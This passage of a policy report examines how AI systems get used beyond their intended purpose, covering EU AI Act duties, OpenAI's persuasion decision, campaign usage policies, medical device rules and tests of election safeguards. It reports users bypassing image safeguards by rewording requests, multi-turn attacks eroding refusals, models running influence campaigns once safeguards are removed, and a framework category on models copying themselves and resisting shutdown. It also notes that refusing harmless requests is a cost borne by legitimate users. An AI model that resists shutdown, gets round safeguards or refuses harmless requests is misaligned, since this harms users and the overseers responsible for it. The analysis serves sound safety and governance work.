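Article 25 covers the hotel group, at least on paper, but it works much less well for private individuals. A company could in good faith sell a writing assistant for polishing letters and exclude every high-risk use. A tenant could still paste in an eviction notice, ask whether it is valid, and move out after the assistant wrongly says it is. A family could ask the same assistant to rank five people who have applied to look after a grandmother.

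The tenant's use isn't on the high-risk list at all, because the entry on justice concerns systems that assist judicial authorities. Recruitment is on the list, but the family is probably not a deployer. The Act's definition leaves out anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, which reproduces the amended text, confirms that deployers' obligations don't apply to purely personal use. (Hiring a carer might not be purely personal, since the family becomes an employer.)

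The Act's drafters probably did not mean to give the family the heavier duties of a provider, because the Act spares private users even the lighter duties of a deployer. One could still argue that the family becomes a provider, because Article 25 also mentions any "other third-party" who changes a system's purpose.

That leaves the following duties:

| Who | What binds them | What the AI Act does not require |
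|---|---|---|
| The tenant or family | Ordinary civil and criminal law | Any deployer's duties, if the use is purely personal |
| The writing assistant's provider | The Act's bans and transparency rules, and the EU's consumer-protection and product-safety law | The high-risk duties, including the assessment of foreseeable misuse |
| The provider of the underlying model | Duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones if the model poses systemic risk | An assessment of this particular use |

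The AI Act doesn't require anyone to ask how often the assistant misjudges eviction notices. Its exemption for private users applies regardless of who is harmed. According to the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, using a system may affect people other than the deployer. The ranking, for example, affects the four applicants the family turns down.

Any further duty to close this gap would have to fall on the companies that supply the system or the model, rather than on the tenant. Nobody can expect a private person to write a risk assessment before asking a question, and the state would need to read people's conversations to check whether they had.

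### Whether to assess the use or the model

People who favour assessing each use separately argue that harm depends on context. In the hospital example, the model's provider can estimate the rate of serious errors, but the number of letters, the share of errors that doctors catch and the share of uncaught errors that injure someone all depend on the hospital. Anyone giving the model a single grade would have to ignore these figures or guess them.

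Grading the model can also penalise good uses of an ability that sounds dangerous. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research from Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability may also let chatbots persuade people of false beliefs, and a measure of persuasiveness alone would not distinguish between these uses.

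The case for assessing models is strongest for abilities that are dangerous almost regardless of the model's stated purpose. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Path to Astra*, describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. A bank's security team and a criminal would ask it to do much the same work. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, which requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. At that stage the model has no customers, so a use-based assessment would cover very little.

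Downstream firms also can't fully assess a model themselves. The hotel group can test whether the chatbot's scores favour men, but it can't find out what in the training caused any bias or whether next month's update will bring the bias back. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties among model providers, firms that fine-tune models, firms that integrate them into products, and deployers, using principles that include control and foreseeability. On that basis, whoever controls a model should test its general abilities, leaving the assessment of a particular purpose to whoever chose it.

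A third argument is that small risks add up. Suppose 10,000 companies build customer assistants on the same model, each assistant has 1,000 users, and one user in 100,000 suffers serious harm each year. Each company should expect one harmed user per century and could reasonably call its risk negligible, but together the assistants would harm 100 people a year. Only the model's provider, or an authority that collects reports from all the companies, could notice this. If the harm comes from a flaw in the model, only the provider can fix it at the source.

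None of these arguments shows that a model-level assessment could replace the hospital's own. Tests of the model can rule out some dangers and measure its error rate, but someone still has to find out what happens on the ward when the model makes an error.

### Systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

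The strictest duties for models apply to those with systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale through products built on the models, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that it can designate further models using criteria that include the number of users, so the classification isn't purely technical.

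According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from the model's use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

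These duties began in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules for listed uses. Until an official standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not asked for a standard on general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers to the code instead, but following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

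The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for managing risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

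The combination still misses some harms. Wrong advice about one eviction is too small to be a systemic risk, and it isn't a listed high-risk use. The same error could become a systemic risk if it reached enough tenants, but someone would have to count them to find out, and the tenants will rarely know that others received the same answer.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Persuasion is difficult to assess at either the model level or the use level. It is a general ability of the model, but the harm depends on who is persuading whom of what, and each conversation may matter very little. OpenAI moved persuasion from model-level to use-level control in April 2025.

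OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for before release and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The first version included persuasion, and its "Critical" threshold was a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops persuasion as a category. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and adds five research categories for risks that OpenAI is studying but does not yet track, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

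OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reason it gave was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. To be tracked, a risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
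- measurable by tests of the model
- severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, so that nobody could cause the same harm on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable

These criteria suit the risks of weapons better than risks to elections. If a chatbot helped the wrong candidate win, the damage to democracy would not be measured in deaths or dollars, so it might not count as severe, however serious it was. It might also fail the last criterion because influence builds up over months, although an election result is hard to reverse. OpenAI's decision follows fairly naturally from criteria that it chose itself.

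Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Her argument is about uses, but it supports testing the model itself, because the provider of a public chatbot has limited control over who uses it.

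In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but said this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

The main defence in Goldman and Kahn's article came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who was anonymous because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe took neither side. He suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still disputed.

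The defence is convincing for organised propaganda. Whether a message is part of a covert campaign depends on who sends it and how many others they send. Testing the model cannot reveal this, but investigating accounts sometimes can. The defence is weaker for unplanned persuasion. If a model slightly favours one side whenever people ask it about politics, no user has broken a rule and investigators have no suspicious account to find. Because the tendency is in the model, a provider could look for it before release. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is also a better reason to put it in a research category than to leave it out of both groups.

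OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. In August, after Astra had come close to the critical cybersecurity threshold, Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still list the same three tracked categories, without persuasion.

Harmful manipulation has, however, come back in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes election interference. For the other three (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets three tiers of capability for each. For manipulation,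 it has no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The new category is also narrower than the word "manipulation" suggests. OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. That description would not easily cover a model that sways users in ordinary conversations without anyone intending it to. Monitoring might eventually reveal the problem, but only after those conversations had taken place.

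## Limiting unintended uses and reassessing after release

Providers and deployers have five main ways to limit off-label use: documentation, contracts and usage policies, restricted access, technical limits such as refusals, and monitoring backed by action against accounts. Each works differently on a judge who borrows a prison score, a caseworker who stops opening the transcript and a blackmailer who searches stolen emails. Roughly, they compare as follows:

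| Measure | Well-meant repurposing | Reliance beyond the tested role | Malicious misuse | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Can prevent it if people read it | Helps a little | No effect | Time spent reading |
| Contracts and usage policies | Can prevent it | Can require checks, but can't prove that they happen | Little effect alone | Loss of harmless uses that the rules also cover |
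| Restricted access | Can prevent it | Little effect | Keeps many people out | Delay, paperwork, exclusion |
| Refusals and other technical limits | Can prevent it | Helps if the design makes checking easy | Stops casual attempts | Refusal of harmless requests |
| Monitoring with account action | Can detect it | Rarely detects it | Can end it, usually after it has begun | Less privacy, mistaken suspensions |

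### Documentation

Instructions for use and model cards can list out-of-scope uses, but the list helps little unless it is precise. *F3 — Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that nobody can audit a purpose such as "for customer service". An auditor can check a system against a description that names the task (product enquiries), the users (existing customers) and the channel (web chat), and excludes financial advice, contract changes and complaints. The guide also recommends recording the reason for each exclusion.

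There is little evidence that documentation prevents unintended uses. In the Loomis case, the prosecutor cited the COMPAS scores despite a warning in the same report against that use. One case can't show how often people ignore warnings, but it does show that a warning can fail when the report also includes the scores.

### Usage policies and OpenAI's campaigning rules

A usage policy makes the warning a condition of service. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, for example, permits some campaign uses and forbids others. It defines political campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use OpenAI's tools to draft a speech that a person will deliver, brainstorm slogans, summarise polls or plan events. It may not use them to mass-produce messages, automate outreach, choose which voter receives which message,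 or run a chatbot that talks to the public.

These rules depend on scale more than on content, so a campaign may put a sentence about taxes in a speech but not in 50,000 personalised emails. OpenAI forbids individualised messages even if someone reads each one before sending it. The distinction makes some sense, because a model can write a different letter to every voter in the country, while a candidate can give only a limited number of speeches. But the boundary is unclear, because OpenAI lists campaign emails among its forbidden examples, yet its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use the company's tools for "everyday writing", which could well include an email.

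OpenAI has switched between broad and narrow versions of its ban on political campaigning. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on the company's forum, quotes an employee who told the *New York Times* that campaigns could use the tools and that only large-scale use was a problem. In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) barred people from building applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how well its tools could persuade individuals. By November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned political campaigning without qualification.

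*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) points out that this formal ban was broader than the company's stated practice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keep the broad wording, and the narrower definition is on the separate help page. A cautious campaign manager who reads only the policy may therefore avoid getting help with speeches, even though OpenAI allows it. The company's reason for the ban has also changed. It now wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt, but it has not set a test for when they have had enough.

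Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political uses since 2024, when it forbade users to promote any candidate, party or issue. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced that rule with a ban on deception, disruption and voter targeting, after users complained that the blanket rule blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. The current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Its section on democratic processes covers deception, disruption and intimidation but doesn't mention voter targeting, although the rules against tracking people without their consent may still cover some of it.

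Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on campaigning at all. It forbids misleading claims about democratic processes, and impersonation, where the purpose is to deceive. Four campaign uses would probably fare as follows:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sending 50,000 voters truthful, personalised emails | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden if the emails don't hide that AI wrote them | Not expressly forbidden |
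| Running a campaign chatbot that discloses it is an AI | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
| Inventing an endorsement from a real person | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive |

The middle two rows show the limits of one company's ban, because a campaign can take the same job to another provider. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. In November 2026, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) described campaigns' use of chatbots as increasing, so the ban has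 not kept chatbots out of politics.

Policies can also address over-reliance. When a customer uses Claude to recommend, for example, whom to hire or evict, Anthropic requires a meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the recommendation. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. This kind of rule suits the asylum summariser's problem, but a provider can't easily tell from its own servers whether the reviewer read the file or just clicked "approve".

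### Restricted access

Developers restrict access by checking the customer or the use before the use begins. OpenAI once did this for applications built on its models. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every application could have caught well-meant but unintended uses early, but it also delayed harmless products.

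Providers now reserve such checks for a few sensitive areas. OpenAI's terms require prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for services that give others direct access to its models. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to its other rules, but each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

Access checks are most useful where a defender and an attacker would ask for the same work. OpenAI gives verified people access to its strongest models for cyber defence, and has offered special access to American state election authorities and registered makers of voting systems. Anthropic has similar verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Independent researchers may struggle to qualify. In describing these programmes, the companies do not say how many applicants they rejected or how many approved users later caused harm,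 so the programmes' effect is hard to judge.

### Refusals and other technical limits

A technical limit works even on people who have never read the policy. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. The estimate doesn't cover how many requests got through or how many of the refused ones were jokes.

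*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested three image-generation services every week from August to November 2024 with the same 400 requests, based on 200 news headlines about eight politicians. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. The 17% figure understates OpenAI's protection, because OpenAI also rewrote requests before generating an image, and only 1% of the rewritten requests still named a politician.

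Many of the headlines described ordinary events such as a rally, so a low blocking rate is not in itself a failure. The inconsistent blocking is more worrying. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64% without any clear change in its policy. Across all three services, only three of the requests were refused every week. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a rephrased version only 25% of the time, so users could often get the picture they wanted by rewording the request.

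Tests from 2026 found that safeguards for text were much stronger than those for images. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran from February to August. All six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections. But every tool that the testers asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced something convincing, including a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

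Some of the failures came from differences in safeguards between products or between modes of the same product. ChatGPT's slower mode would only make the memo with a "fictional" watermark and refused to remove it, but the fast mode removed it on request. An image tool from the company Runway drew a scene of ballot tampering but showed ordinary letters instead of ballots. The testers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots.

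The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October. Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six image generators (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). Norden and Harris also report that users can easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular models (*The Second AI Election*, 2026).

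OpenAI has improved how it handles requests to depict election interference by producing cartoons instead of realistic pictures. This restricts legitimate users less than a refusal would, since a satirist, for example, still gets an illustration.

A test of a safeguard should measure how often it blocks legitimate uses as well as how well it prevents harmful ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of the requests, respectively. A model that refused everything would have scored 50%, because half the requests were legitimate.

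The scores fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations, in which the tester worked step by step towards an influence operation, a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion through fake people or content. A determined user can exploit even a 6% failure rate by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. This is one reason providers also watch accounts over time.

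Anthropic also compared its models with and without safeguards by asking them to plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards and training, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks. This comparison is better evidence than a count of refusals because it shows what the models would have done without safeguards and training.

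### Monitoring and account action

Monitoring sometimes catches organised misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Each request might have looked like ordinary journalism. By the time OpenAI acted, legitimate outlets had published some of the work, according to a researcher quoted by Ahmed.

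A provider that finds a violation can respond in steps. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal, which matters because a filter can easily misclassify a researcher who studies propaganda as someone who produces it.

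The number of violations is a poor measure of success because it depends on the rules. In 2024, less than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections. Anthropic found that a small proportion of those broke its policy, mostly through political campaigning. A year later it allowed much of that campaigning, so the count could have dropped sharply even if no user had changed their behavior.

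Finding little harm is also ambiguous. After the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that election-related influence operations had used its models to go viral or build lasting audiences. Its enforcement may have worked, the operations may have been weak, or the successful ones may have escaped notice. Bernard points out that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations doesn't mention any that used the company's own generative AI, and the same three explanations could apply there.

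### What open-weight models remove

The measures above mostly assume that the model runs on the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The provider then has no accounts to close or logs to read. Users can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model and can train the model further to weaken its refusals. The provider can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous use.

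The developer's remaining ways to limit unintended uses are documentation and a licence. Meta, for example, forbids people to use its Llama models to create or promote disinformation, according to Bernard. A licence may restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does little to stop an anonymous propagandist.

Whoever runs an open model decides whether to have safeguards, as the image study illustrates. StarryAI, the service that blocked nothing, used a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from Stability AI. Stability AI's late increase in blocking on its own service did not affect StarryAI's customers. StarryAI could have added its own filter, so open weights don't rule out safeguards.

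Open weights also have advantages for a deployer. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines, test the exact version it will use and decide when to change it. But the provider loses later controls, so its assessment before release matters more. Society also has to rely more on measures outside the model, such as criminal law and the rules of the platforms where people post the model's outputs.

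### How an approved use drifts

A use can also change without anyone breaking a rule. *F3 — Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use* gives the illustrative example of a chatbot that starts by answering common questions and gradually takes over complaints and refunds, although nobody ever assessed it for binding financial decisions. In an online shop, this might happen over a year:

| Month | What the chatbot does | Why the change seems harmless | What it does to the risk |
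|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers questions about returns from the help pages | This is the approved use | A wrong answer costs a customer a phone call |
| 3 | Also looks up orders | Customers ask where their parcels are | It could reveal one customer's order to another |
| 6 | Recommends whether to grant each refund | Staff still decide | Staff may stop checking |
| 9 | Grants or refuses refunds under €50 by itself | Staff accepted 98% of its recommendations | Nobody catches a wrong refusal |
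| 12 | Does the same with a new model | The new model scores better on general tests | The shop's own tests no longer apply |

The decision in month 9 relies on a misleading number, the 98% of recommendations that staff accept. Staff might accept that many because the chatbot is nearly always right, or because they have stopped reading the cases. The shop could find out which by having someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendations.

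Suppose customers ask for 2,000 small refunds a month and the chatbot wrongly refuses 3% of them, or 60. If staff catch half of these mistakes, 30 customers a month lose money they are owed. Removing the staff doubles that to 60, even though the model is as accurate as before.

### What should trigger a new assessment

The shop could have caught the drift by agreeing in advance which changes require a new look. The guide's triggers are:

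- a new type of data
- a new group of users
- a new use of the output, such as acting on a recommendation automatically
- a new channel or setting
- a material change to the underlying model
- a new country

The list should also include new connected tools, which can turn an error in the system's text into an incorrect payment, and changes in the provider's terms, which may forbid something a deployer already does. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021.

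A trigger doesn't always require a new assessment from scratch. Under the guide's recommended procedure, the system's owner describes the proposed change, the reason for it and an initial estimate of the risk. The risk team then approves the change, rejects it or asks for a full assessment. If the business can't wait, the team can approve a limited version under closer monitoring, with an expiry date that only a formal renewal can extend. For the refund chatbot, the assessor would rewrite the five-part description, check the legal class again and replace the old estimate of harm. If the new purpose were on the EU's high-risk list, the deployer might also take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

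This procedure catches only changes that somebody reports, so the deployer has to look for unreported ones. At least once a year, it should compare the approved use with logs, incident reports and help-desk tickets. It should also ask staff whether they have used the system for something they weren't sure was allowed.

For busy systems, the guide suggests an automatic alert when more than 5% of a week's queries fall outside the approved topics. That threshold is too high to catch rare but serious uses. A shop's chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a week could decide 500 refunds without setting off the alert. A better rule would lower the threshold as the possible harm rises, and a review should start if the chatbot automatically refuses even one refund.

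Topic counts also don't reveal over-reliance. The deployer can detect it by tracking how often staff overrule the system, how long they spend on each case and how many decisions they later reverse. A falling overrule rate is a good sign only if staff still notice errors planted to test them.

### Who must tell whom

In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring, systematically collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in practice. Deployers hold much of that data, so Article 26 requires them to monitor the system and inform the provider. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened.

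Refunds in an online shop aren't on the high-risk list, so these duties wouldn't cover the chatbot. The shop can write similar duties into its contract with the chatbot's supplier. The supplier would warn the shop before replacing the model, early enough to rerun the tests, and the shop would report wrongful refusals to the supplier. Customers also need a way to reach a person who can reverse a decision, because a wrongful refusal that nobody complains about will be recorded as correct.

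## Medical software and chatbots used outside their purpose

The law imposes monitoring duties on makers of medical devices, whereas an online shop has to write them into a contract. Medical regulators have the longest experience of regulating products by their intended use, and they have also had to decide what happens when a doctor uses a product for a purpose not on its label.

### How a device gets its label, and why doctors may depart from it

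The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Davis (2024) describes how the requirements depend on a device's risk. Makers of high-risk devices typically have to run clinical trials. Makers of moderate-risk devices can instead show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already cleared. Low-risk devices need little more than registration, although all makers must report adverse events.

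Regulators clear a medical device for a stated task in stated patients. The FDA, for example, approved the Wingspan stent to open narrowed arteries inside the skull in patients who have repeated strokes because of the narrowing. A doctor who puts one into a patient without that condition is using it off-label.

American doctors may use devices off-label because the law separates selling a device from practising medicine. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) section, the statute that governs the FDA does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" in a genuine doctor-patient relationship. States license and discipline doctors. Several professional associations support appropriate off-label use, which is the most common practice for many devices in children's medicine. The doctor must know the product well and have sound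 scientific grounds for using it this way, and an injured patient can still sue.

Manufacturers have less freedom. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a device's intended use depends on the firm's "objective intent", which its claims, its advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of sale may show. If a firm only knows that clinicians use a cleared device in another way, that does not prove it intends that use. But if the firm promotes the use, the FDA can treat the promotion as evidence of misbranding.

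A firm may also have to warn people about uses it advises against. The manual for the da Vinci surgical robot cautioned against using it to remove the prostate of an obese patient. As with the COMPAS scores, the person making the decision went ahead despite a written warning. A surgeon in Washington State operated on an obese patient, who suffered serious complications and died four years later. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Davis calls the operation off-label, though the court didn't.

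### What changes when the device is AI

An AI device can fail on patients unlike those in its tests without anyone noticing, because its output looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a tool detects 95% of skin cancers in people with light skin and 70% in people with dark skin. If light-skinned patients account for 90% of the cancers in the trial, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. A clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin would get a much lower rate, even if it followed the label exactly.

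The maker of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by urgency, has explored how to monitor its performance across skin tones when British data on some groups are scarce. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns that gaps in performance may be invisible before release and appear only in a broader population. A fix that improves results for one group can also make them worse for another.

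Doctors may not know that a device contains AI. Davis cites a sample of 119 FDA-cleared devices. For 15 of them, the makers' websites advertised AI but the clearance documents didn't mention it. A doctor considering an off-label use needs to know what kind of patients the software's training data came from, but is unlikely to ask about this if the device looks like ordinary equipment.

A single question can change what a language model is used for. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool that helps family doctors look for lung cancer on X-rays of patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it to report on suspected cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers. The tool is now being used to assess lung disease in general, although its maker has changed nothing.

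European device makers normally define the intended use first, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks. Onitiu and colleagues want makers of medical language models to work backward as well, considering who might use the model, what new hazards could arise and what different tasks it could perform before settling on an intended use they can honestly claim. This resembles varying one feature of a use at a time, except that the results can change the stated intended use.

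### The AI Airlock workshop

In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators test how well existing rules work for new products. Its second phase included seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The programme held a workshop on intended purpose on 5 February 2026. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run the workshop and wrote it up. Participants came from the MHRA, the National Health Service (NHS), its advisory body NICE, industry, clinical practice and universities, and included AI specialists and patient representatives. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not the agency's policy.

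TORTUS, one of the two language-model products examined, listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes and letters. Its maker has certified it as Class I, the lowest class of medical device, without outside review. It was unclear at what point a note-taker starts to support clinical decisions, which would probably move it into a higher class.

TORTUS also ran its own tests, which appear in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company split each note into short passages and picked out those that neither the transcript nor the doctor's added context supported. A language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. In one example, a note recorded that the patient had never worked with asbestos, although nobody had said so. This error could make a doctor less likely to consider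 an occupational lung disease.

In 580 real consultations, 39% of notes contained at least one faulty passage when the company switched off its two safeguards, and 20% did when both were on. These figures are high partly because one faulty passage is enough to count the whole note. Without the safeguards, only 2.9% of passages were faulty on average.

Nearly all the improvement came from a safeguard that checks the draft against its sources and removes or rewrites unsupported text. The other safeguard blocks improper instructions typed by users. It worked in simulated consultations, where testers had planted such instructions, but had no significant effect in real ones, because doctors rarely tried to manipulate the system. A developer who tested only against attacks would have overestimated this safeguard's usefulness.

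These passages may show the product leaving its purpose, or they may simply be mistakes. TORTUS calls them "drift" and argues that they take the product into functions that belong to a higher class, but it also accepts that a device's class depends on its intended medical purpose, not on its failures. The distinction matters more to the assessor, who has to choose a remedy, than to the patient. An invented sentence calls for better error control, whereas a feature that deliberately suggests diagnoses calls for new evidence and probably a new class. The test also used a language model to assess what could affect care, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

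The other product was Nu, a chatbot that coaches people in the weight-loss programme of Numan, a digital healthcare company. Some of them take anti-obesity medication. Numan regards Nu as a wellness tool and not a medical device, and asked participants to judge four versions of it, the later ones hypothetical:

| Version | What Nu would use | How participants tended to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No personal data, only general lifestyle advice | Fairly easy to defend as wellness |
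| 2 | Data on diet, sleep, activity or weight | Still easier to defend than the later versions |
| 3 | Blood test results that a clinician has reviewed | Much closer to a medical purpose |
| 4 | Blood results, plus a memory of earlier conversations | Closer still, since memory may begin to resemble monitoring |

No single feature marked the boundary. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps is usually lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They also compared telling a user about "low iron" with telling them about "iron deficiency", and noted that even "low iron" becomes more medical if Nu then recommends supplements. Features that are harmless separately can therefore add up to a medical product, and a company that reviews each one alone may miss this. The discussion was limited by a technical fault that prevented a live demonstration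 of the prototype, and the group never agreed on a threshold.

### What the participants concluded and recommended

Workshop participants thought that a product's function and the risk it creates should ultimately decide whether it is a medical device. They also gave weight to phrasing. In their view, a chatbot that says "You have this disease" is giving medical advice, while one that says "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is hard to accept as a general rule, because a frightened patient may well act on "may", and the workshop report itself explains that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis in a device for lay users.

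They doubted that lay users would notice when a product went beyond the scope it was tested for, and suggested relying on outside clinicians and the health system as "smoke detectors". Doctors can also become less alert. They may read TORTUS's notes less carefully as it proves more accurate, much as caseworkers might stop opening the asylum transcripts.

For manufacturers, the participants recommended:

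- building in technical limits, such as confining answers to approved topics, disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, or sending users to a professional when they describe something serious
- watching internal performance data and customer reviews for signs of off-label use
- telling users about important model updates and newly discovered risks
- avoiding names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools without a clinical purpose

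They wanted the MHRA to classify products by the risk their outputs pose to patients, define direct diagnosis more clearly for language models, and create a way to report devices used outside their purpose. They also asked it to make clear that registering a Class I device is not a mark of quality. For wellness products, they proposed light oversight and a public "disqualification statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it prevents the gradual addition of new functions. The MHRA could not enforce such statements, because products that aren't devices are outside its remit.

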